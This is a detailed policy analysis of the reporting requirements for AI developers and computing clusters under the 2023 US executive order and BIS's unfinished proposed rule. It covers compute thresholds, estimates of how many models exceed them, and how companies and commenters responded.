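| What they report | The cluster's existence, location and computing power | The foreign customer's identity and the training run |
| Interim threshold | A cluster that meets the three conditions | A model that needs more than 10^26 operations and trains on such a cluster |
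| What the order told Commerce to do | Require reports | Propose regulations |

The emergency powers act lets a president regulate certain dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. President Barack Obama declared one in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. President Biden said in a letter to the Speaker of the House, on the day he signed the 2023 order, that sections 4.2(c) and (d) took further steps under that emergency. The duty under those sections therefore covered only foreign customers, while cluster owners had to report regardless of who used their machines.

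The interim threshold for foreign customers was also harder to meet, because both the model and the cluster had to be large enough. If a foreign company had rented 20,000 H100s for 146 days, its model would have passed 10^26 operations, but the cluster would have been too small, so the cloud company would have had nothing to report. An American developer doing the same would have had to report the model.

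BIS published its proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. It combined the reporting of AI training with a broader plan from an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. Under that plan, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however little computing the customer bought, and collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts linked to particular foreign persons or to countries that attackers used heavily.

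For AI training, BIS proposed to cover models that either met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern", and that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. The definition did not include the 10^26 figure. The Secretary of Commerce would have set and published binding technical conditions later. This would have let Commerce respond quickly to new methods, but a cloud company reading the proposal could not yet tell which training runs it would have to report.

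Cloud companies would have had to report when they had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in such training. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, knowledge included being aware that such a transaction was highly probable, so a company could not avoid reporting by deliberately ignoring the signs.

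Heim and colleagues thought cloud companies could estimate a customer's training compute without reading its code or data, because billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. A customer could try to evade this by splitting a training run among several providers, so Heim and colleagues recommended monitoring the computing speed available to each customer as well as the total compute used. They also suggested extending the checks to American developers, whose reports the government otherwise had few ways to verify. They cite criticism from a telecommunications advisory committee that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, threaten privacy and make American cloud companies less competitive.

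The duty to report computing clusters covered owners of every kind, while a separate rule dealt with cloud providers' foreign customers. People sometimes confuse the two. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes the cluster threshold as a rule for cloud providers and concludes that the order showed reporting by cloud providers to be workable. The order could not have shown this, because the rule on foreign customers never took effect under it.

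When President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, the cloud rule was still a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy, lists it as neither enacted nor finalized. The revocation removed the instruction to report foreign customers' AI training, but left in place the 2021 order behind the identity checks. A March 2026 notice continuing the cyber emergency (Federal Register, 2026) still lists the 2021 order among the steps taken to address the emergency, and lists only the 2023 order as revoked. Commerce could therefore still pursue the identity checks under the 2021 order, but a duty to report AI training would need another legal basis.

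## What Commerce collected

Section 4.2(a) of the order listed three subjects on which developers had to give the government information:

- training, meaning any work a company was doing or planning in order to produce a dual-use foundation model, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- weights, meaning who owned them, who held them, and what physical and digital security protected them;
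- red-team results, along with anything the company had done to improve them or to make the model safer.

The order required companies to report on the security of training separately from the security of the weights because the two face different threats. Even if the weights were safe from theft, a saboteur could still change how the finished model behaves by altering the training data or code.

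The order tied the red-team results to testing guidance that NIST was to write by 26 July 2024. Until NIST had written it, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four topics:

- whether the model makes it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it can find software vulnerabilities and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them;
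- whether it can use software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- whether it can replicate itself or spread, for instance by copying its weights to other computers.

The wording on influencing events is vague. It most naturally describes a model that acts through other programs, such as one that sends emails or operates a machine, but a company could also have read it to include online propaganda.

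These topics are narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control. A company that had tested its model only for help with nerve agents could have argued that it had no red-team results to report yet. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the scope inconsistently. It repeated the four topics in the introduction to its proposed rule, but its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The proposed regulation refers only to "relevant" red-team testing and doesn't list topics or mention NIST.

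BIS's proposed rule would also have let it ask for "other information" about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities and risks that concerned national security. In the Federal Register, BIS attributed this category to section 4.2(a), but that section, as reproduced in Stanford HAI's public tracker of the order, contains only the three subjects above. Section 705 might have supported the extra questions anyway, but BIS could not fairly claim that the president had told it to ask them.

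### The January 2024 survey

The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, so a company had nothing to file until Commerce asked. Under BIS's existing survey regulations, too, nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*.

Khan (2023) told a House committee on behalf of Commerce on 13 December 2023 that BIS would issue "ongoing surveys" asking American developers how they were building advanced models and keeping them safe and secure. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the survey at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution on 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued it. According to Stanford HAI, she said that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data for review. If the survey followed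 the order, that was an exaggeration, because most new language models were far below the 10^26 threshold.

BIS had to find the developers itself, and any it overlooked had no duty to report. BIS said it sent the questionnaire only to companies developing or planning models. That excluded cluster owners that did neither, although the order required them to report too. BIS may have contacted some of them separately, but its account of the survey doesn't mention doing so.

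Officials did not name the recipients. SiliconANGLE (2024), relaying a report in Wired, listed OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services among the companies whose sensitive projects the government would learn about. All three were obvious candidates, but the list came from journalists and does not establish that any of them received or answered the questionnaire.

BIS does not appear to have published the survey questions. It wrote in the Federal Register that the survey collected information "responsive to the requirements of section 4.2(a)", so the questions presumably covered training, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. It is unclear how BIS asked companies to calculate training compute or how much detail it wanted on security. The survey probably did not fully cover biological models, since BIS was still planning a separate survey of them in September.

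Secondhand accounts of the questions can be unreliable. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of Raimondo's remarks, describes the order as requiring information on who owned the training data, but the order's ownership question was about the model weights.

The companies' red-team results may have been difficult to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to meet a common standard. One company might have measured how often its model refused dangerous requests about viruses, while another measured how much its model improved a novice's laboratory plan. Both results would have concerned biological weapons, but an official could not have used them to decide which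 model was more dangerous.

### What the government learned

Three days after BIS issued the survey, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that Commerce had used the DPA "to compel" developers to report vital information, especially safety test results. It listed this among the 90-day tasks that agencies had completed. Companies had probably not answered a detailed questionnaire in three days, so the claim most likely means that BIS had sent it. Stanford HAI rated the task "in progress", noting that Commerce had not disclosed who had to comply, and found no further conclusive evidence by 31 May.

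Members of Congress learned little more from the department. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, questioned Raimondo about the use of the DPA at a budget hearing in June 2024. *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the reporting, says she answered by citing other uses of the act, such as for semiconductors.

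The first good evidence that companies answered came in September, when BIS referred in its proposed rule to "companies that completed the survey" and explained how the rule would treat those that had already submitted complete information. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, has the clearest statement of what they submitted. It states that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters capable of such training.

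The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) contains the same sentence, so it adds little independent support. Neither statement gives the number of companies or describes any results. Neither mentions the ownership or protection of model weights, though a short list of achievements could easily omit this.

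The red-team results probably came mostly from models below the threshold. Companies can only red-team models that exist, and BIS wrote in September that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". BIS may have asked about smaller models than the order's interim conditions covered, or companies may have volunteered the information. Alternatively, a company may have privately trained a larger model and told only the government.

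Evidence that the answers changed what the government did is harder to find. The anniversary statements do not connect the answers to any decision that BIS had said they would inform. In its proposed rule, BIS cited a public tracker from the research group Epoch AI as evidence of the size of existing models. This citation does not prove the survey was uninformative, because BIS could not freely publish answers that section 705(d) kept confidential.

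BIS called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey" in its September press release. If it was a pilot, it may have served mainly to help BIS design the permanent system. That description seems inconsistent with the White House's announcement in January that developers "now must share this information", and with the order, which required reporting "on an ongoing basis".

At the same time, the government was learning about AI models through a separate testing program. The US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, signed voluntary testing agreements with two leading developers in 2024, and by the order's first anniversary it had tested one new model before release. Government staff examined models themselves in this program, while the survey gave BIS the companies' own accounts of their tests.

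### How quarterly reporting would have worked

The proposed rule would have replaced occasional questionnaires with a standing duty to report. A company would have had to work out whether it was covered and, if so, email BIS by the quarterly deadline (15 April, 15 July, 15 October or 15 January). The email would only have had to identify the training runs and clusters. BIS would then have sent questions about the order's three subjects and the "other information", and could have asked about more.

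Suppose BIS had made the rule final by early 2025 and a developer was planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations from 1 September to 30 November on a rented cluster too small to require reporting. The table shows how the procedure would have applied to this developer. The dates of BIS's actions are invented because the rule set no deadlines for BIS.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The developer emails BIS about the run, because 1 September is within the next six months |
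| 22 April | BIS sends its questions |
| 22 May | The developer's 30 days to answer end |
| 2 June | BIS tells the developer that its answer on physical security is incomplete |
| 16 June | The developer's 14 days to correct it end |
| 20 June | BIS asks the developer to clarify another answer |
| 27 June | The developer's seven days to clarify end, unless BIS grants an extension |
| 15 July | The developer reports the planned run again |
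| 15 October | The developer reports that the run is under way |
| 15 January 2026 | The developer reports the run for the last time, as part of the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The developer sends seven quarterly emails affirming that it has nothing to report |

These periods are in calendar days, so weekends count. The proposed regulation mentions extensions only for clarifications. If the corrected answer on physical security had still been incomplete, BIS would have kept sending it back, allowing another 14 days each time for a response.

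The developer could have stopped writing to BIS after October 2027, nearly two years after it finished training. If it had planned another large run in the meantime, it would have had to notify BIS again, and the count of seven quarters would have restarted. The long follow-up period makes some sense in an industry where companies train a new flagship model every year or two. Without it, BIS could not have distinguished a company that had nothing planned from one that had forgotten to report.

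BIS left it unclear how much the developer would have had to repeat in July and October. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that a company with no "additions, updates, or changes" since its last report could confirm that. But the proposed regulation provides a short form only for a company with no reportable activity at all, and a run that continues as planned is still a reportable activity. Read literally, the regulation would have had BIS send a full set of questions every quarter. Neither side probably wanted that, and BIS could have corrected the wording in a final rule.

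The advance notice was the most useful part of the design. BIS would have heard about the imagined run four and a half months before it began, early enough to ask about the security plan while the developer could still change it. But the notice depended on the developer planning ahead. A developer that decided on 16 April to start training on 1 May would not have had to tell BIS until 15 July, although a cluster at the reporting threshold could have passed 10^26 operations by the end of May.

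BIS could have received red-team results after a model's release even from a developer that followed every rule. Suppose the imagined developer tested its model in December and released it on 5 January 2026. It would have reported to BIS on 15 January. If BIS had sent its questions on 20 January, the answers would have been due on 19 February, more than six weeks after release. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released". BIS could have better served that aim by requiring the results a fixed number of days before release. In its comment on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute called quarterly reporting a good first step but thought such a snapshot had limited use without more context.

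BIS had not decided how to keep companies' answers secure. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but its proposed regulation had companies email their notifications. A notification would have contained less than the later answers, but a company's training plans for the next six months would still have interested competitors and foreign intelligence services.

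### The cost to companies

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year covered all new respondents together, and it thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, the average would have been

5,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours per company per year,

or about 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. With only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

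BIS did not explain how it reached the figure. Eighty-three hours looks low for a first report, which would have needed engineers, security staff and lawyers, but more plausible for a quarterly update. The direct cost was small compared with the cost of training. Even at $1,000 an hour, 333 hours would have cost about 0.5% of Heim and Koessler's estimate for a single training run at the threshold. BIS's estimate covers only the time spent on reporting, not any harm to a company if its answers leaked.

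BIS planned to collect the reports under the clearance the White House budget office had already given for BIS's industrial surveys. Federal agencies generally need such clearance before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. BIS considered the extra 5,000 hours too few to require a new estimate for the whole survey program.

### What companies did not have to do

Companies did not need approval to release a model, so a developer could have reported that its model gave novices real help with biological weapons and then released it without violating the reporting requirement. Other laws might have applied, and officials who read the report could have pressured the company.

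Companies did not have to run red-team tests. The order's interim wording covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", and a company that had conducted none could have said so. This created a mild incentive to test less, since testing for dangerous abilities gave a company more to disclose. The incentive was probably weak in practice, because the leading developers already tested their models for their own reasons, the public would not have seen the results, and a large developer that reported no tests would have faced further questions.

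The proposed rule set no safety or reliability standards, though BIS said in its September press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that these technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". Companies would have had to report what their tests found, but the rule did not define a failing result. It also did not require an outside auditor to check the answers, though BIS could have asked follow-up questions and section 705 would have allowed an inspection.

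Companies also did not have to publish anything, so neither the public nor businesses deciding whether to use a model would have learned more about it from the reporting.

### The final rule that BIS never issued

The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the change of president. To finish the rule in that time, BIS would have had to consider every comment, write responses and finalize the text. Because BIS had classed the proposal as a significant regulatory action, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs would also have had to review the final version before publication.

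It is unclear whether BIS drafted a final rule, and there is no clear sign that it sent one for review. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry based on a copy of the document from 15 November, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized. BIS had not issued a final rule when the order was revoked, so no company ever had to file a quarterly report. The January 2024 survey is the only collection of information from AI developers under section 4.2(a) that BIS has publicly described.

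## How many developers and models were covered

BIS did not publish the number of companies that received the January 2024 survey. The proposed rule's estimate of up to 15 companies is not a count of those recipients.

| What is being counted | Figure in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Companies that received the January survey | Not published |
| Companies above the thresholds for models and clusters together | Between zero and 15, by BIS's estimate in September |
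| Models above 10^26 operations | None officially reported by July |
| Clusters above 10^20 operations per second | No separate official figure |

The BIS survey included companies that were only planning a large model, so it may have covered more companies than had crossed a threshold. One developer can have several models above 10^26 operations, and a cloud company can own a reportable cluster without training any models itself.

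### BIS's estimate

In the Federal Register, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters in September 2024. Federal agencies have to consider whether a new rule would burden many small businesses, and a rough range was enough for BIS to explain that this one would affect only large technology companies.

The range is surprisingly wide for an agency that had been questioning developers since January. BIS may have kept it vague to protect the companies' answers, since readers could easily have guessed which companies were meant by an exact figure such as two. It may also not have known who owned the largest clusters, because it sent the survey to developers. The order also did not specify a numerical precision, so it was unclear whether some clusters, such as xAI's Colossus, exceeded the threshold.

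Most of the companies in the estimate were probably cluster owners, because BIS wrote in the same passage that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Neither statement covers plans, which companies also had to report, so more companies could have reported than were already above a threshold.

BIS supported its remark about models with an April 2024 report in which Epoch AI found few models trained with 10^25 operations or more. But Epoch AI also predicted in the report that the largest models would pass 10^26 during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, which suggested that BIS's remark would soon be out of date. BIS did expect the number of companies to grow, and noted that the Secretary of Commerce could limit the growth by updating the thresholds.

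Heim and Koessler also knew of no model that a developer had officially reported above 10^26 by July 2024. But official reports are a poor guide to how many such models exist, because many developers do not publish their compute totals. Even at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, Heim and Koessler found only one officially reported model on the European market, Inflection-2. They relied on outside estimates for others, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

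### How outsiders estimate training compute

Epoch AI estimates training compute from whatever a developer has disclosed. If the developer has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data, the usual formula gives a fairly precise total. Otherwise Epoch has to work from less direct evidence.

| Evidence | Example | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and training data | Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
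| Number of chips and length of training | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Cost of training and the price of renting chips | Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Scores on standard tests | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The last method estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each test, Epoch fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute of another model from its score, and takes the median of the estimates.

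Epoch tested the method on models whose totals it already knew, leaving each one out of the data used to fit the curves. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third too low, and more than four times the true figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering, because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

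An error of this size can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Epoch estimates from test scores that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold. Outsiders cannot determine the true figure, but OpenAI could have provided it from its own records, which is a good argument for having the government ask developers for it.

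### Biological models above 10^23

At least one model had passed the biological threshold before President Biden signed the order. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that training xTrimoPGLM-100B took about 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Researchers at China's Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap built the model to work with protein sequences. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total.

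The hardware provides a second check on Epoch's estimate. The researchers used 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies that they averaged about 18% of their maximum speed, which is low but believable.

It is unclear whether the order covered this model. Epoch describes BioMap as a Chinese company, but *xTrimoPGLM* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the project's leader at BioMap Research in California. Training had also ended four months before the order. However, the requirements to report who held a model's weights and how they protected them could still apply to a finished model.

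ESM3 is a clearer case. EvolutionaryScale, an American startup whose founders had worked at Meta, announced the protein model on 25 June 2024, according to Fortune (2024). EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the model was trained with more than 10^24 operations, more than ten times the biological threshold. Heim and Koessler counted only one biological model in a paper published the next month, but they relied on Epoch's earlier study, so there were already at least two. EvolutionaryScale might have argued that ESM3 did not learn "primarily" from sequence data, because it also trained on the structures and functions of proteins, but that would have been a strained reading of a threshold meant for such models.

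Epoch found over a dozen more models below the threshold but within a factor of ten of it, and the compute used to train biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year. It also noted Galactica-120B, a language model trained with more than 10^23 operations and partly on protein and gene databases. The lower threshold probably did not apply to it, because most of its training data was not biological.

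No complete count exists for 2026 of biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI has cataloged 1,196 biological models released since September 2024, including some general language models, but has compute estimates for only a small subset. The largest specialized models used around 10^24 operations. Universities built most of the models in the catalog, so reporting at the biological threshold could have involved academic laboratories as well as large companies. The reports might also have contained few test results, since developers reported testing only 2.3% of the models for risky abilities.

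### The first models above 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's language model Grok-3 as the first in its data above 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the threshold, and considers this one of its more precise estimates. xAI released the model in February 2025, less than six weeks after the revocation.

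Going by release dates, no known general-purpose model crossed the threshold while the order was in force. But the reporting duty depended on training, which comes before release. Suppose xAI used 200,000 H100 chips, the size it planned for Colossus after doubling it, at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed. Training would have taken

4.6 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 200,000 × 989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days.

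Even if Grok-3's training had continued until the last day of February, it would have started in late December and passed 10^26 operations about 15 days later, in early January. With fewer chips, it would have started earlier. Grok-3 therefore very probably crossed the threshold before 20 January 2025, and the order also covered xAI's plans for it. It is not publicly known whether xAI told the government about the model.

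In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted two publicly available models above 10^26 in April 2025 and about 30 above 10^25. By mid-2025, Epoch's list of models above 10^25 had grown to 33, but only two, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26.

The figure for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is much less certain. Epoch lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but calls the estimate speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may have been below the threshold. Another eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. The true number of models above 10^26 in mid-2025 could therefore have been one, or several more than two.

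### Whom the duty would reach in 2026

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. It brings the number of models with published estimates above 10^26 to three, from two developers, xAI and Anthropic. The true number is almost certainly much higher. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest known run is more than a year old, the most likely reason is that developers have disclosed too little about their newer runs.

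In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. It first projected the size of the largest training run from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it had been in the past, and counted the models above the threshold.

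The projection may be too high if developers move away from ever-larger pre-training. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI departed from its pattern of scaling up pre-training after GPT-4.5 disappointed it. If GPT-5 had grown as much as previous generations, its pre-training would have needed about 10^27 operations. Such a shift would leave fewer models above the threshold, unless developers used the saved compute for later stages of training. The projection may also be too low, because Epoch leaves out models that companies keep private. It also counts models built from the same original training run as one, whereas the order's wording could have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate model.

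The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list came from only 12 developers, seven of them American. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. At the same ratio, 30 models above 10^26 would come from about 11 developers, six or seven of them American. The real number of developers is probably lower because fewer companies can afford the larger runs.

The model threshold would therefore most likely reach the five companies that Epoch treats as leading developers in its data on chip use: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. The cluster threshold would add companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. These three, Google and Meta together held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The largest data center Epoch knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, far above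 the cluster threshold. BIS's upper limit of 15 companies may still be roughly right two years later, though smaller cloud companies could push the number above it.

A fixed threshold would cover many more models over time. Kumar and Manning forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81. Some would come from foreign developers outside the reach of an American rule. They also tested a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast for that threshold stayed between 14 and 16 new models a year. A moving threshold could have kept Commerce's workload stable, but Commerce would eventually have stopped asking about models at 10^26, even if they turned out to be dangerous.

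### Reporting with few models above the threshold

The duty could have been useful even when no finished model exceeded 10^26 operations, because it also covered plans. If the proposed rule had been in force on 15 October 2024, the notification due that day would have covered training runs planned up to 15 April 2025. xAI would have had to mention the run that produced Grok-3 if that run had not yet begun. BIS could then have asked how the company was protecting it, even though a count of existing models would have found none above the threshold. Officials could also have learned from cluster reports which companies had enough chips to start such a run at short notice.

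The reporting duty might also have affected companies before they had anything to report. Heim and Koessler argued that a company that has to describe its security measures and red-team results has a strong incentive to have some, because it does not want to look irresponsible to the government. A developer planning its first model above the threshold would have felt this pressure while it could still change its plans. The effect is plausible, but the order did not last long enough to provide good evidence of it.

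A high threshold also left out the models that people were using. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took less than 4 × 10^25 operations each, so a developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a model of that size would not have had to report it under the 10^26 threshold. If a developer never wrote to BIS, officials could not have told from the reports whether it was below the thresholds or had failed to comply.

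## How companies and other commenters responded

In July 2023, three months before President Biden signed the 2023 order, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test models before release, protect unreleased weights, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They were therefore already familiar with much of what the order later required companies to report. The main additions were advance notice of training plans and reports on computing clusters.

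The order also made the reporting compulsory. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, explained that the voluntary commitments let companies choose what to share and when, and quoted a critic who complained that they left "lots of wiggle room". Under the proposed rule, BIS would have chosen the questions and the deadlines.

### What the developers and trade associations asked for

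A few leading developers commented on the proposed rule in October 2024. According to Bullock, who reviewed the published comments, none of them objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer questions. It also asked BIS to adjust some definitions and handle the answers securely.

OpenAI asked for tighter limits, under which BIS would collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security and use it solely to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. The order describes its purpose in nearly the same words, but making that purpose a strict limit could have stopped BIS from using the reports to design new rules for developers. It might also have prevented some uses that BIS had said it planned, such as deciding whether to invest in defenses against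 an adversary's misuse of AI.

Developers may have disliked the rule without openly opposing it. BIS also controls exports of advanced chips, so AI companies had reason to stay on good terms with it. Donald Trump had promised to revoke the order if he won the election that November, so a company that disliked the rule could have waited for the result.

It is unclear whether any company refused to answer the January 2024 survey. BIS did not say whether every recipient answered, and it could have settled a refusal privately.

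Three trade associations were more critical than Anthropic but also accepted some form of reporting: the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce, and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which commented in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). All three wanted fewer reports, better security and clearer instructions.

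On this evidence, the developers and the trade associations differed mainly in how much they wanted to reduce the work of reporting. But a trade association's letter is usually a compromise among its members, so it is weak evidence of what any single cloud company or chip maker wanted.

SIIA also gave a clue to what BIS had asked in the January survey. It suggested refining the parts of "the survey" on benchmarks (standard tests) of general performance and on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It advised BIS against focusing on whether a company would "pause" development, and pointed out that outside evaluators do not usually decide whether a model is suitable for release. Such specific suggestions make it likely that some of SIIA's members had seen questions on these subjects. If so, the survey went into more detail than the order, which does not mention general performance benchmarks.

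Among the comments discussed here, only the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, called for the rule to be withdrawn completely. It argued that the order misused the Defense Production Act, and predicted that the rule would deter innovation through red tape and put proprietary information at risk. It wanted the government to rely on voluntary cooperation with companies instead.

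### Whether compute was the right trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank on technology policy, agreed that the government would benefit from data about the AI industry. But it argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that compute was a poor way to decide which models to ask about, because a model trained with a great deal of compute could be harmless and a better-designed model trained with less could be dangerous. It wanted BIS to set performance thresholds and update them as AI improved. It noted that Commerce's own AI Safety Institute had recommended in draft guidance that developers assess risk from a model's capabilities.

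Supporters of the rule conceded much of this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, listed several ways a model could become more capable without more pre-training. A developer could fine-tune it, connect it to other software, or let it do more computation while answering, as OpenAI did with its o1 model. MIRI still considered compute the best measure available. The youth organization Encode Justice took a similar view in *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, but wanted BIS to modify or replace the compute thresholds as soon as it could. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, supported the thresholds as an interim measure in *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024).

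The Center for Data Innovation's performance thresholds could not have applied to planned training runs, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Choosing the tests would also have been difficult. SIIA warned that popular benchmarks were imperfect, that developers might game them, and that the field would probably move on to others.

BIS could have used compute for planned runs and added a performance threshold for finished models. This would have covered small models with alarming abilities that the proposed rule would have missed. But developers, including many small firms the proposed rule did not affect, would have had to test their models to learn whether they needed to report. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have used compute to decide which companies had to notify it, then asked those companies about red-team results. This was probably a reasonable compromise for 2024.

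CCIA and SIIA wanted every company to calculate compute the same way, but did not ask BIS to stop using it as a measure. They recommended principles that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, had published after the January survey. Adopting these principles could have settled some of the questions BIS had left open about how to count compute.

### How often to report

BIS defended quarterly reporting as frequent enough to keep the government informed and regular enough to help companies plan. The Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports, while two other trade associations, CCIA and SIIA, would have accepted reports once or twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

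All three associations thought BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year for each company was much too low. The Chamber said a company would have to involve its lawyers and the teams that ran its computing infrastructure, built and tested its models, and forecast customers' demand for computing. That is a fair criticism, but none of the associations offered its own figure. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the average would have been about 3,300 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees. The Center for AI Policy considered the cost minimal compared with that of developing large models or running computing clusters.

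The associations had a better argument about repeated reporting. All three asked whether a company had to keep reporting a model or cluster that it had already reported and was still using, which the proposed regulation left unclear. CCIA suggested letting companies affirm that the activity was continuing. This would have removed much of the unnecessary work without delaying new information to BIS.

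Annual reporting would also have required each report to cover plans more than six months ahead. Suppose companies reported only on 15 January and described their plans for the next six months. A developer that decided in March to train a model from August to October would not have told BIS until the following January, after the run had ended. Reports every six months would have avoided this gap for runs planned far enough ahead. MIRI thought quarterly reporting was about right and that reporting less often than every six months would not be enough.

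Even with quarterly reports, BIS might not have learned promptly of a sudden decision or discovery. MIRI suggested that a company should notify BIS within about one business week if it unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold, since a developer might otherwise be tempted to start a risky run just after filing a report. MIRI also proposed adjusting the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs.

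Other commenters wanted some model capabilities reported quickly. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a one-week deadline for disclosing unexpected dual-use capabilities. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense.

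Encode Justice wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before or after a large training run and in the two weeks before a model's release. It cited a press report that one leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a model. The team reviewed the model again after release and judged it unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that, under the quarterly schedule, BIS might not have learned of such a case for two and a half months.

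| Commenter | Preferred schedule |
|---|---|
| US Chamber of Commerce | Annual |
| CCIA and SIIA | Annual or twice a year |
| Anthropic | Twice a year |
| Center for AI Policy | Quarterly |
| MIRI | Quarterly, with notice of unplanned runs within about a week |
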